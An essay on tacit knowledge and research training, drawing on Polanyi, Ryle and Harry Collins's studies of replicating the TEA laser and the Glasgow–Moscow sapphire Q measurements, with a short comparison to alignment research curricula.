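# Tacit Knowledge and the Limits of Written Curricula in Research Training

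## What does it mean to know more than you can write down?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge or ability that its holder uses but has not stated, or cannot state, in words, formulas or diagrams. An entomologist relies on it to sort new insect specimens into species. A newcomer who has read all the published descriptions may be able to recite the features that separate two families of beetle and still not know which family the beetle under the microscope belongs to. Michael Polanyi, the physical chemist turned philosopher who named the idea, used the example of the insect specialist in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). He wrote that, with some 800,000 kinds of insect on record, a taxonomist becomes expert at classifying new specimens only after many years of professional practice.

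Explicit knowledge is knowledge set out in words, formulas, diagrams or code that a reader can use, and codification is the work of turning tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. The definition of tacit knowledge covers both what a researcher could write down in an afternoon but has not, and what she could not write down however long she tried. Much of the argument about how to train researchers depends on telling these apart, which is hard to do from outside because the student finds the same gap in the textbook either way.

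### Polanyi's account of tacit knowing

Polanyi developed his account in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and then in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". He came to the subject from science, and in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) he recalled finding no rule for how a scientist hits on a good idea for an inquiry, and no firm rule for verifying or refuting the answer.

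If scientists reach sound conclusions without such rules, they must use some other process, and Polanyi modelled it on ordinary eyesight. When a person moves a hand in front of her eyes, its image changes in size, shape and colour, yet she sees one hand that stays the same. She does this by taking account of many clues, including objects at the edge of her view, the tension of her eye muscles and the state of her inner ear. The effect weakens when she has fewer clues. For example, a finger seen through a pinhole in a sheet of paper seems to swell as it comes closer, because the paper hides everything around it.

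Polanyi called our awareness of the finger *focal* and our awareness of the clues *subsidiary*. We attend from the clues to the object. Someone who feels his way in the dark with a stick at first notices only jerks against his palm. With practice he feels the tip of the stick touching things, and he relies on the jerks as clues without attending to them. Polanyi found the same structure in physical skills, in recognising a face, in using words and in discovering a scientific theory. Subsidiary awareness need not be unconscious. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of his whole body, though he could not state the principles by which he keeps his balance.

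In Polanyi's account, a person who attends directly to a clue stops using it as a clue. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can paralyse himself, and a person who says "table" twenty times while attending to her lips and tongue will find that the word loses its meaning. Polanyi allowed that this loss of meaning is hardly ever complete, and he accepted that motion studies, which break a skilled movement into its elementary acts, can be useful in training. Experts can analyse their own skill, but they have difficulty doing so while performing. In Polanyi's view, the analysis will still be incomplete, because a learner who has mastered every fragment has yet to find the knack of coordinating them.

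Sometimes the rule behind a skill is known but does not help people perform it. Polanyi's standard example is riding a bicycle. A rider who tips by an angle $\alpha$ at speed $v$ has to steer into the fall, along a curve whose radius $r$ is proportional to $v^2/\alpha$. With gravity included, the formula is $r \approx v^2/g\alpha$ for small angles in radians, so a rider travelling at 5 metres per second who tips by six degrees needs a curve with a radius of about 24 metres. Nobody stays upright by calculating this, and many competent cyclists have no idea how they balance, or have a wrong idea.

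Explicit instructions become useful as a learner absorbs them through practice. Polanyi imagined someone who has never seen a car and learns a driving manual by heart. He has to match the illustrations to the actual levers and pedals, then try out the operations, and as he improves, the text moves to the back of his mind. Polanyi concluded that all knowledge, not only the kind that is hard to state, is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge, because even the clearest text is useless until a reader understands and applies it.

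He also found experimental support. Around 1950 the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify them when asked. Another psychologist, Eriksen, challenged the result in 1956 and accepted it in 1960. The experiment supports the claim that a person can act on knowledge she cannot state. It leaves open whether someone else could state it for her, since the experimenters had the list of shock syllables.

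Polanyi held that tacit knowledge can be passed on only by example, because nobody can define an art precisely. *Tradition and Practical Knowledge* (Nyíri, 1988) quotes the central passages of his *Personal Knowledge*. In Polanyi's account, an apprentice watches the master and tries to do the same, and so "unconsciously picks up the rules of the art", including rules that the master does not know he follows. This takes a degree of submission, since the apprentice has to copy before he can criticise. Polanyi's medical example is a student learning to hear an abnormally strong second heart sound. Descriptions of the diseases that produce it are useless to a student who cannot recognise it. He has to listen to patients who definitely have the symptom alongside patients who definitely do not, until he can satisfy an expert that he hears the difference.

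Polanyi argued that a teacher can pass on a skill without being able to tell all of it. Instructions always leave a gap, he said, which the pupil closes by his own intelligent effort, and in closing it the pupil finds something the teacher could not have told him. This seems right, but it gives the pupil a larger part than the picture of master and apprentice suggests. It also leaves open how much a pupil who makes the discovery himself needs the master in the room.

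### Ryle on knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had already reached a similar conclusion by a different route. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) attacked the view that acting intelligently means first considering a true proposition and then acting on it. He imagined a clever chess player who gives a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them, but may still play badly.

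A defender of the view might reply that the opponent never really took in the maxims. Ryle answered that the player has to recall the right maxim at the right moment, see that it fits the position and see how to apply it, each of which he can do well or badly. If doing these things well required a further maxim, applying that one would require another, and no intelligent act could begin. He made the same point with a pupil who understands an argument's premises and conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds a new premise, that if the premises are true then so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this too, but still does not see that the conclusion follows. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference is being able to make the inference. In the same way, a good experimentalist exercises his skill in making experiments, not in reciting maxims of technology.

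Later philosophers have challenged the regress argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes Carl Ginet's reply that a person leaving a room acts on her knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, without stopping to consider any proposition about doors. If people can use facts automatically in this way, the regress need not start. In 2001, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. In the standard counterexample, a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truly tells a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil now knows the fact but still cannot swim. Defenders of the theory often answer that he does not yet know it in a *practical* way, an idea that critics find obscure. The dispute matters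 little for research training, because neither side thinks that hearing the sentence is enough to teach the pupil to swim.

Ryle and Polanyi differ on a point that matters for training. Ryle thought it always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. He dismissed as a "shuffle" the suggestion that such a person knows the rules implicitly, but Polanyi said something close to this about the apprentice and the master. On Ryle's account, the book of chess maxims could be complete and its reader would still play badly, whereas on Polanyi's account the book could not be complete. Nyíri doesn't entirely agree with either. Ryle had described a sailor boy who can tie complex knots but probably cannot say how, and Nyíri points out that a detailed vocabulary for knots would remove the difficulty, which means the boy's knowledge was tacit only because nobody had given him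 the words.

A course of reading can therefore fail a student in two ways. It may omit an instruction that could be written down, and then someone should write it. Or the student may have the instruction but be unable to apply it, in which case more text is unlikely to help and practice might. Ryle wrote in his later book *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated", with inculcation being a gradual process.

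### Alignment research and its written curricula

Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of it is experimental. In an ordinary week, a researcher might test whether a language model gives worse advice after training that rewards it for agreeing with users. She writes the code, or directs an AI system to write it, and starts several training runs. One fails for reasons unrelated to what she is testing. She reads a few hundred of the model's answers to check that the score measures what she meant it to. She and a colleague disagree about whether an odd result is a bug or a finding, and she drops one experiment to make time for another. Other alignment researchers work mainly on theory, and spend their time writing definitions, attempting proofs and searching for counterexamples.

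The paper from such a project normally gives the question, the method and the results. Readers seldom learn from it why the researcher came to distrust her first score or why she dropped an experiment.

A written curriculum consists of reading lists, textbooks, method guides and exercise notebooks that a learner can work through without meeting the author. In alignment research, the reading list covers papers on how AI systems might come to pursue the wrong goals and how to detect or prevent this. Textbooks and guides explain how neural networks train and how to set up common experiments. Exercise notebooks contain explanations and unfinished code, which the learner completes and runs. When her code crashes or produces a number far from the expected one, she finds out without a teacher that she has misunderstood something.

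### Reading, solo practice and close contact

A learner can acquire a research skill in three ways. She can read about it, practise it and see the results with no experienced person present, or work closely with someone who already has the skill, watching and taking corrections. Most skills draw on more than one of these, and the interesting cases are those in which reading and practising alone are not enough, even together.

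Not all tacit knowledge needs a mentor. Polanyi's favourite example is riding a bicycle, and Nyíri could not remember anything like an apprenticeship when he got his first one. He had seen other people ride, but he learned by falling off until he sometimes stayed on. The subjects in the shock experiment had no teacher either, and what they learned was tacit in the strictest sense, since they could not report it even after they had learned it. Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* accordingly describes apprenticeship as a far more effective route to tacit knowledge than inadequate words combined with trial and error. This claim is weaker and more plausible than the one in *Personal Knowledge*, where Polanyi uses the word "only".

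The cyclist and the shock subjects have something in common that the medical student lacks. A fall comes at once and leaves no doubt about its meaning, and so does a shock. The student with the stethoscope hears a sound whether or not he has understood it, and nothing in the sound corrects him. He needs someone who knows which patients have the symptom. (Nyíri draws his own line elsewhere, between technical skills such as cycling and social skills such as speaking or counting, which a person cannot pick up outside a community that already has them.)

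Alignment research involves both kinds of work. Getting a training run to finish is somewhat like cycling, because failure is usually quick and visible, and a determined beginner can learn much of it alone from error messages. Research taste, the judgement that guides choices of problem, experiment and interpretation before the results are in, seems more like using the stethoscope. A poor choice of problem may not become apparent for months, and even then the beginner may blame bad luck or her own coding. This is a reason to expect practice alone to teach research taste slowly, but it does not show that a mentor teaches it any faster.

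In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins found that nobody could get a new type of laser to work without having spent time in a laboratory that already had one, as he recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). This is roughly the evidence one would want to show that a skill needs close contact, with some people failing despite good written instructions and hard practice, and others succeeding after spending time with someone who had the skill.

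## What happened when laboratories tried to build a laser from published papers?

The laser Collins studied was small, fairly cheap and, in hindsight, simple in principle. In a carbon dioxide laser, an electric current passes through a gas mixture and gives the carbon dioxide molecules extra energy. Infrared light of the right wavelength releases that energy as it travels back and forth between two mirrors, growing stronger on each pass. Denser gas can store more energy, so in the late 1960s many laboratories tried to make gas lasers more powerful by raising the pressure. Nobody had publicly reported getting beyond about half an atmosphere until early 1970, when a Canadian defence laboratory announced a laser that ran at full atmospheric pressure.

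The difficulty was spreading the current evenly through the gas. At very low pressure, the current spreads as a glow. Above a few thousandths of an atmosphere, it usually collapses into an arc, which overheats the gas along one thin channel and leaves the rest unexcited. In his master's report at McMaster University, *Design of a Double Discharge TEA CO2 Laser*, McClare (1972) described the glow as a more or less structureless volume of luminous gas and the arc as a single bright, crooked line. The glow was unstable at the currents he needed and turned into an arc if it lasted too long.

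The Canadian laboratory therefore used pulses too short for an arc to build up. It also sent the current across the laser instead of along it, which shortened the gap and kept the voltage manageable. Physicists called the device the transversely excited atmospheric pressure laser, or TEA laser. The early version had a row of pins facing a metal bar. A later one, the double-discharge laser, had two smooth electrodes and a small preliminary discharge that released electrons into the gap, which helped the main current start everywhere at once.

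The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would already have had. Someone who had already built a pin-bar laser could build another in a few days. A double-discharge laser might take several weeks, because the parts were harder to machine. So if a competent laboratory failed to build a laser, lack of money was unlikely to be the reason.

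### How Collins traced the skill

For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied other laboratories that tried to copy the device. In the summer of 1971, eighteen months after the first news of it, he found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were building one, two of them run by the government and five in university departments. He found them by asking at each laboratory who else was working on the problem. To check that he had missed nobody, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, which turned up three laboratories, went through research grant applications, which turned up four, and searched for papers that cited the original work, which turned up only one. He already knew of them all. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

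Other sociologists had traced scientific influence through questionnaires and citations. Collins objected that these methods pick up only what scientists know they have learned. He wanted a test that did not depend on anyone's memory, and for a laser that test was whether it worked. In *Cracking the Crystal in STS*, a 2018 interview, Fetz and Collins discuss how easy this was to check, since a working TEA laser would make its target smoke or burst into flames. Collins had no such easy check when he moved on to gravitational-wave detectors, because the physicists disagreed about what a working detector should detect.

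Even running the laser was an imperfect test of a copy, because one that failed on a given day was not necessarily badly built. One scientist told Collins that laboratories seldom demonstrated their big lasers because the machines ran perhaps one day in five, and nobody could predict which day.

### Papers, visits and middlemen

The laboratory Collins called Origin invented the laser and first operated it in early 1968, but the work stayed secret for two years. A journal then rejected Origin's first article as not particularly interesting, so most British scientists heard of the device from a short note in *New Scientist*. A fuller article appeared in June 1970, and about thirteen papers a quarter then cited it.

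Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Some thought the early articles would have misled a builder more than they helped. A member of Origin told him that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done the thing, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Scientists could learn from the literature what others had achieved, but they had usually heard already through conference gossip.

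The laboratories that copied the laser successfully had visited, telephoned or exchanged people with a laboratory that already had one. Collins mapped twelve such links. In four, somebody moved for a long period, as a visiting fellow, on a student placement or to work at the source laboratory. The other eight consisted of visits and telephone calls. These involved much less contact than Polanyi's apprentice had, and the calls make it harder to use the study as evidence that some knowledge cannot be put into words, because a telephone carries only words. Somebody could have written down whatever a builder learned from a call, if they had known he needed it.

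Even after a visit, laboratories that tried to build a laser often failed and had to go back or telephone again. One group outside the original seven built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, but it did not work, and the group gave up without being able to explain why. In the Fetz and Collins interview, Collins remembered a clearer pattern, in which everyone with a working laser had spent time with people who had one, and nobody whose laser failed had done so. The 1974 paper supports his account of the successes much better than his account of the failures.

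Every laboratory that passed on the skill had already built a TEA laser itself. Collins reports in a footnote that two respondents tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed. This suggests that personal contact helped for more reasons than scientists being more forthcoming in conversation than in print. If that were the only reason, a well-informed middleman should have been nearly as useful as a builder. Unlike a middleman, a builder can compare a learner's half-finished machine with his own. Still, two failures are weak evidence, since visits to actual builders also failed so often.

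### The electrodes and the transformer

Two episodes show what the written instructions lacked. The first concerns the electrodes of the double-discharge laser. Current tends to arc from sharp edges, so designers used the Rogowski profile, which is flat in the middle and curves away at the sides along a line defined by an equation. A source laboratory gave another laboratory the equations and the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. The second laboratory could not manage to make the electrodes. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had shaped its electrodes roughly with templates and a file, and an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated that collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

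The equations fix the position of every point on the surface, but they do not include a tolerance. One more sentence could have told readers that a rough approximation would do. As far as one can tell, nobody at the source laboratory was hiding this, because nobody there seems to have known it. Contact with a successful laboratory therefore did harm in this case, since it passed on the mistaken belief that a rough approximation would not work. The people who could have helped were those who had tried something cruder.

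McClare's report is a useful independent check. The standard Rogowski shape would have been inconveniently large for his apparatus, so he modified it, made a wooden pattern and cast the electrodes in aluminium. He smoothed them with emery paper, leaving a few pinholes in the surface, and the electrodes worked well enough that he did not try to improve them. Richardson, Alcock and colleagues built much more powerful lasers at the National Research Council of Canada. They even got their best results from a slightly roughened cathode, the negative electrode (*A 300-J Multigigawatt CO2 Laser*, 1973).

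Although a builder could ignore pinholes, the shape of the electrodes mattered. When McClare tried narrower electrodes, whose edges curved away over half an inch instead of a full inch, they arced at voltages where the wider pair had reliably produced a glow. He could not have learned this from the equations alone, but he found it in a short experiment and wrote the result down.

The other episode concerns inductance, the tendency of a circuit to oppose changes in current. A scientist at Origin told Collins about a laser at another laboratory whose success depended on the inductance of its transformer. Builders at the time thought this inductance quite insignificant, and the scientist said he recognized its importance only because of his previous experience. Anyone who copied the laser with a different transformer might have built one that did not work, even if it matched the original in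 every respect its makers had thought to mention.

Lower inductance shortens the pulse, and a short pulse ends before an arc can form. McClare explained this in 1972 and kept his circuit compact to reduce the inductance of the connecting wires. This kind of knowledge was tacit for a while and then became explicit, which makes it rather different from the cyclist's sense of balance.

The source laboratories could not have given a full list of what mattered, because they did not fully understand their own lasers. One developer of the double-discharge laser told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how it worked. Physicists were still working out the details in 1973. Lamberton and Pearson had earlier concluded that ultraviolet light from the preliminary discharge started the main one by knocking electrons out of the cathode. Richardson and colleagues photographed the discharge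 in their own design and found it brightest near the opposite electrode, which suggested to them that the ultraviolet light was freeing electrons throughout the gas. Each explanation may be right for its own design. A builder who combined parts of two designs would have had little theory to guide him.

### Secrecy and rivalry

A simpler explanation for why the papers were not enough is that scientists left things out on purpose, and Collins gathered plenty of evidence for this. He thought the early articles did little more than claim priority, and one respondent complained of a growing number of "pseudo publications" that look like full scientific articles but leave something out. In person, scientists would answer a visitor's questions without volunteering anything, which seemed open but still protected whatever the visitor did not know to ask about. One scientist told Collins that he had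 always told the truth, "but not the whole truth".

The British universities saw one another as competitors. A funding body had turned down one application because the project resembled another university's, and small laboratories worried that larger ones would use their ideas to get ahead. The seven British laboratories formed twenty-one possible pairs, and in eight of these neither laboratory had heard of the other's work on the laser. They still made no contact after Collins told them the names. He later deliberately told one laboratory about useful progress at another, but this had no effect either.

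The exception was the British defence laboratory he called Grimbledon. It was well ahead of the universities and had little to fear from them, so it helped them until the number of enquiries became a burden. Personal ties also mattered a lot. Six of the twelve links developed from earlier exchanges of information, and one in North America began because a scientist had been best man at the wedding of someone at the source laboratory. Nearly every laboratory preferred to give information to people who had something to give back.

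Rivalry therefore explains a good part of what Collins saw, including why the electrode problem lasted so long, since the laboratory with the file and the one with the equations were in the same country. It also makes it harder to compare reading papers with visiting laboratories. If the papers were deliberately incomplete, their failure is weak evidence about what full and honest instructions could have achieved.

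But secrecy cannot explain everything. Nobody could have concealed the transformer's importance before anyone had noticed it. Collins reported that visitors could miss crucial elements even when they examined a laser closely and their hosts had nothing to hide. Origin and another North American laboratory published details of their lasers, received visitors from all over the world and sold patent rights to two Canadian firms, which also got engineers' drawings and continuing consultancy. Origin had good reason to want its paying customers to succeed, so the consultancy suggests that drawings were not enough even between partners, although it may only have been a normal part of such a contract.

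In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), a later study of another measurement that proved hard to repeat, Collins counted deliberate concealment as one of five kinds of tacit knowledge. The difference between concealment and ignorance matters a great deal to someone designing a curriculum, because researchers who are willing to help can share what they had withheld but not what they don't realize they know.

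### From the sociology of a laser to tacit knowledge

Collins had never heard of tacit knowledge when he began this work. He explains in the Fetz and Collins interview that it started in 1971 as a master's dissertation at the University of Essex called "The Sociology of the CO2 Laser". He had been reading Peter Winch, a philosopher who applied Wittgenstein's later ideas to social science, and took from him the idea that scientists learn to build a laser the way people learn a language, by joining a community that already speaks it. When he submitted a paper to the journal *Science Studies*, a referee, who he later learned was the sociologist Michael Mulkay, remarked that he was really talking about tacit knowledge and pointed him to Polanyi. Collins added the term to the paper and its title.

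Collins has had mixed feelings about using the term "tacit knowledge" ever since. It made him an expert on the subject, but he thinks Polanyi was concerned with personal understanding and instinct, whereas he had been thinking about how a way of life spreads. His doubts affect how to read the study, in which he recorded who learned from whom and whose laser worked. A direct test of Polanyi's claim would have required him to ask builders to write down everything they could, and then see whether a newcomer succeeded with those instructions.

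Collins returned to the subject with the physicist R. G. Harrison in *Building a TEA Laser* (1975). Its subtitle, *The Caprices of Communication*, echoes his earlier description of the transfer of scientific knowledge as "capricious". In *Changing Order* (1985), he used the laser as one of three case studies of replication, or making someone else's experiment or device work again.

The course notes *Collins* reproduce his summary from the book. No scientist had built the laser from written sources alone or with a "middle man" as informant. Even if the informant had built one and talked freely, a learner was unlikely to succeed without extended contact, and might fail even with it. Collins added that the skill passed invisibly, in that scientists did not know whether they had it until they tried to build a laser. He concluded that this pattern makes sense if a crucial part of the ability is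 tacit.

The 1985 summary makes a stronger claim than the original paper. It says extended contact is necessary, but eight of the twelve links on the map involved no long-term move, so the map supports the claim only if repeated visits and calls count as extended contact. The evidence also comes from interviews with a handful of laboratories, which were not randomly assigned to read papers or visit other laboratories. Laboratories whose members had friends at Origin or Grimbledon may have had more experience with lasers to begin with. Collins noted that the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already had.

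In 1974 he wrote that he could not say categorically that no laboratory could ever build the laser from published sources, because a good laboratory might reinvent it without reading anything. Grimbledon and a French laboratory had been no more than six months behind Origin with the double-discharge design. Origin itself had no one to learn from, and got its first laser working by trial and error while others insisted that the principle could not work. At least a strong laboratory with time to spare could therefore build a working laser on its own, so close contact seems to have been a way to avoid months of trial and error rather than the only way to acquire the skill.

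Collins also warned that his case suited his argument unusually well, although he meant the argument to cover theoretical science too. The field was new, so few of the scientists had picked up the relevant skills during their training, and the work was experimental, so the skills were visible in the apparatus. In an older field, a student might absorb the same knowledge early and never notice learning it from anyone. Her success with a published method would then be weak evidence that the method was complete.

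Written instructions were improving while Collins was writing. A then-recent article in the *Review of Scientific Instruments* contained scale drawings, photographs, manufacturers' part numbers and directions for making a special machining tool. One American university laboratory decided to build a laser from it and first telephoned the writers to ask whether the tolerances were correct. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium and to pay someone else to machine them. Collins did not yet know whether the laser would work. If his 1985 summary covers this laboratory, the laboratory either failed or owed part of its success to the telephone call.

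By the mid-1970s, at least one British builder had moved on to other problems. In *A high stability TEA CO2 laser system*, Maggs recalls taking a research fellowship at Essex in 1974, where he tried to combine everything then known about TEA laser design. He wanted to make the pulses consistent in power and shape, reduce radio noise from the discharge, and exceed the one or two pulses a second of existing machines. His laser, designed for a hundred pulses a second, worked, but the steel box that contained its radio noise was eight or nine feet long and very hard to move to Edinburgh.

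## Why do written methods leave out what matters?

Rivalry among the builders complicates the evidence from the TEA laser. Collins later found a better case, in which a Moscow group was willing to help physicists at Glasgow University repeat its measurement. Even so, the Glasgow group did not succeed until about a year after the two laboratories began to exchange visits. Collins interviewed the Glasgow physicists and watched them work in the summer of 1999, so he could ask what they had learned from their visitor but not from print.

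### The quality factor of sapphire

When someone strikes a bell, it rings until the energy of its vibration has leaked away. The quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly this happens. If an object vibrates $f$ times a second, its vibration falls to half its original size in a time

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{Q}{f}\approx 0.22\,\frac{Q}{f}$$

An object with a high Q also has a very pure tone, because it responds strongly only to frequencies within a band about $f/Q$ wide. This matters to physicists who search for gravitational waves by using lasers to detect tiny movements of mirrors. The mirrors vibrate slightly even when no wave passes, and a high Q confines most of that vibration to a narrow band, where it is less likely to hide a signal.

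For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported Qs of up to $4\times10^8$ in sapphire at room temperature. Laboratories at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow got above about $5\times10^7$. The crystals were small and vibrated around 40,000 times a second. At that frequency, the vibration of Moscow's best crystal would take about 37 minutes to halve, and that of the best Western one less than five. (Collins writes of ringing that lasts tens of years, which cannot be right for these crystals.)

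To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread or wire around its middle, clamps the ends of the loop above it and pumps the air out of the chamber. An oscillating electric field sets the crystal ringing. She then switches off the field and follows the decay with a laser that reflects off a dot of aluminium on one end of the crystal. Energy escapes through friction between crystal and thread, through the thread itself, through the clamp and into whatever air remains. The losses add up:

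$$\frac{1}{Q_{\text{measured}}}=\frac{1}{Q_{\text{crystal}}}+\frac{1}{Q_{\text{everything else}}}$$

Suppose the crystal has a Q of $4\times10^8$, but losses elsewhere would limit even a perfect crystal to $5.7\times10^7$. The experimenter will measure $5\times10^7$ and may conclude that the crystal is mediocre. Almost all mistakes lower the reading, so the Western groups could not tell from a low reading whether the sapphire or their own technique was at fault.

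In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards, a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the group tried twenty different suspensions with it over three weeks but never measured a Q above about $2\times10^7$. He came back the next summer with another piece. He and the group spent ninety hours in the laboratory in a week, and in mid-June 1999 they measured a Q of over $10^8$, the first such reading in the West. A sample of American-grown sapphire gave a similar result, so the Russians' success had not depended on special crystals. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

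### Five kinds of knowledge that pass by contact

Collins used the case to sort what one experimenter can learn from another in person into five kinds:

- *Concealed knowledge*: the expert keeps back the tricks of the trade, or the journal has no room for them.
- *Mismatched salience*: a new and difficult experiment has indefinitely many variables that might matter, and expert and learner pay attention to different ones. The expert doesn't realise what the learner needs to hear, and the learner doesn't know what to ask.
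- *Ostensive knowledge*: the learner has to see or feel the thing itself, because words, diagrams and photographs do not convey it.
- *Unrecognized knowledge*: the expert does something in a certain way without realising that it matters, and the learner picks up the habit without either of them noticing.
- *Uncognized knowledge*: people do something without knowing how they do it, as when they form acceptable sentences in their native language. Collins also calls this kind "uncognizable", to allow for the view that nobody will ever fully explain such abilities.

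An earlier version of the paper has a clearer example of unrecognized knowledge than anything in the sapphire case. Collins wrote in 2000 that Stradivarius passed on his varnish to his apprentices, and that people had only just realised how important its characteristics were.

Two of the things the Glasgow group learned from Checkhov made each attempt quicker. They had been pumping air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before every measurement. He pumped for half as long and accepted a vacuum ten to a hundred times poorer, because he could learn most of what he wanted at the higher pressure, and he saved the best vacuum for a final run. He also hung the crystal on as short a thread as possible. A crystal loses a lot of energy if one of the thread's natural frequencies is close to its own, and this is less likely with a short thread because its natural frequencies are further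 apart. The Glasgow group had used suspensions about as long as those planned for full-scale detectors.

Collins classes both details as either concealed knowledge or mismatched salience, without choosing between them. Experimenters are unlikely to report the vacuum they used in trial runs, and the length of the thread looks like something to choose for other reasons. A book by the Moscow physicists included a diagram of a crystal on a very short thread, but it wasn't marked as an instruction, and Collins remarks that a reader could easily have taken it for a schematic drawing.

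The clamp was different, because physicists already knew that it mattered and had described it. It has to grip the thread sharply where the thread enters, but not so sharply that it cuts through. By watching Checkhov, the group learned how many tiny adjustments to the clamp were worth making when the Q came out low. Collins calls this ostensive knowledge, since we have no exact language for how much care to take.

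Checkhov also brought very fine Chinese silk thread, whereas the Glasgow group had been using steel piano wire. The Russians had found by trial and error that other silks gave lower Qs. Fine tungsten wire could do about twice as well as silk, but it needed polishing to just the right degree and made the clamping more critical. The leader of the Glasgow group, whom Collins calls Donald, thought silk was more forgiving because it compresses in the clamp. The group therefore used silk for most runs and saved tungsten for the final measurement. Collins classes the choice of thread, and some of what the group learned about clamping, as a mixture of mismatched salience, ostensive knowledge and unrecognized knowledge.

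He gives the same mixture for the grease between thread and crystal, which turned out to be critical. The Moscow physicists had written in their book that a fatty film was important, and gave pork fat as an example. The Glasgow group had been using a laboratory grease and changed to supermarket-style lard after watching Checkhov. In one of his methods, they greased a thick Italian thread, wiped off most of the lard and hung the crystal from it, which left a thin ring of grease on the crystal. They then took the crystal down and hung it again with the fine silk in the ring. Too much grease makes the crystal wobble, and too little makes the thread stick and slip. In the other method, Checkhov greased the silk by drawing it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The group found by trial and error that only some people had suitable skin, and they recorded in their notebook a switch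 from "George-grease back to Fred-grease".

Collins found no uncognized knowledge passing between Moscow and Glasgow, because the two groups already shared a broad scientific language. He expects this kind to appear only between people with very different scientific outlooks. It is also the only one of the five kinds that nobody could write down without first explaining how the ability works, so the case supports Polanyi less than it may seem to.

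Collins has since published most of the details. A laboratory with his paper in 1997 would have known to use a short thread, fine silk and lard, and to save the best vacuum for last, but not how much lard to use. An experimenter told Collins that he could "sort of tell" from the look of the band of grease, which he attributed to having done it before. He could also check his judgement against the Q he then measured, so a patient beginner could presumably learn to judge the amount alone, after many bad runs.

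Collins's study cannot show that contact was necessary, partly because he builds contact into his definition of tacit knowledge. He also reports that an Australian group briefly mentioned its independent replication in July 1999, using a tungsten wire. An American group seems to have measured high Qs in glass by an entirely different method.

### Why the Glasgow group kept going

A laboratory that fails to repeat a result has to decide whether to try again, arrange a visit, give up or announce that it cannot confirm the original. The choice depends a good deal on whether its members believe the result. One physicist told Collins that his laboratory regularly built helium–neon lasers as staff projects, and that lining them up took great patience. He said that nobody would believe such a laser could work without already knowing it, but "once you know it will go you can do it."

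Western physicists had reasons both to believe and to doubt the Moscow figures. The figures broke no known law, and a falsely high Q is hard to get by accident. Kip Thorne, a well-known theorist at Caltech, had in effect sponsored Braginsky in the West for two decades. But one scientist said the experiments involved a lot of "black magic", and Robert Dicke, a famous American experimentalist, had publicly disagreed with Braginsky over an earlier result. The Russians had also let people think they might have special crystals from military work. Western scientists might have used a university's standing as a rough guide, but weak ties after the Cold War left them unsure how to rank Russian universities.

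The Glasgow group came back from its week in Moscow convinced that the Russian measurements were right, although it had not seen a single high Q, and it stayed convinced through months of failure. When the three weeks of work on Checkhov's crystal came to nothing, the group emailed him. He replied that he had checked the Moscow notebooks and that this piece was not as good as he had said. Collins points out that in research on the paranormal, people would take such a sequence almost as proof that the effect did not exist, but Donald told Collins that he still had no doubts.

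Donald put this down to having worked with the man for a week, saying "you either trust them or you don't." He had also seen Checkhov make small predictions about the group's own apparatus. Checkhov would say that a certain change would make the result worse, and when the group made the change, it did. Readers can't get this kind of evidence from a published paper. But the same trust would have kept the group at work even if the Moscow figures had been wrong, and only the reading in June 1999 settled whether they were right.

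### Reporting how hard it was

Donald said "patience" when asked what the group had learned most of all. Before Checkhov came, if several runs in a morning gave the same Q, the group was tempted to accept it as the true value. Checkhov would spend days making tiny changes before he believed such a figure. Collins treats this as knowledge about the skill rather than part of the skill. Someone who expected to learn to ride a bicycle in a minute would fall off for a few minutes and decide that bicycles cannot be ridden. He adds that measuring Q is more like golf, because it stays difficult even after the first success.

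Scientific papers seldom contain this information. *Restricted Science* points out that the methods section usually gives only an overview, and articles rarely describe the problems researchers had or how long they took to solve them. Collins therefore proposed that experimenters add a "second order measure of skill", a short report of how hard a procedure was to get working and how hard it remains. He had developed the idea with Trevor Pinch and Larry Carbone in a 1996 paper.

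In his made-up example, a group took some 17 months to get its first result, after around 165 runs of about a day each. The group now needs around 7 runs for a new sample, with a range of roughly 1 to 13, and each run takes about two hours. The example also includes a chart of how many runs each of the last ten samples took. A reader who had failed for a month would learn that she had made perhaps a fifth of the attempts the group first needed, and that an expert could now expect to finish in about fourteen hours of runs.

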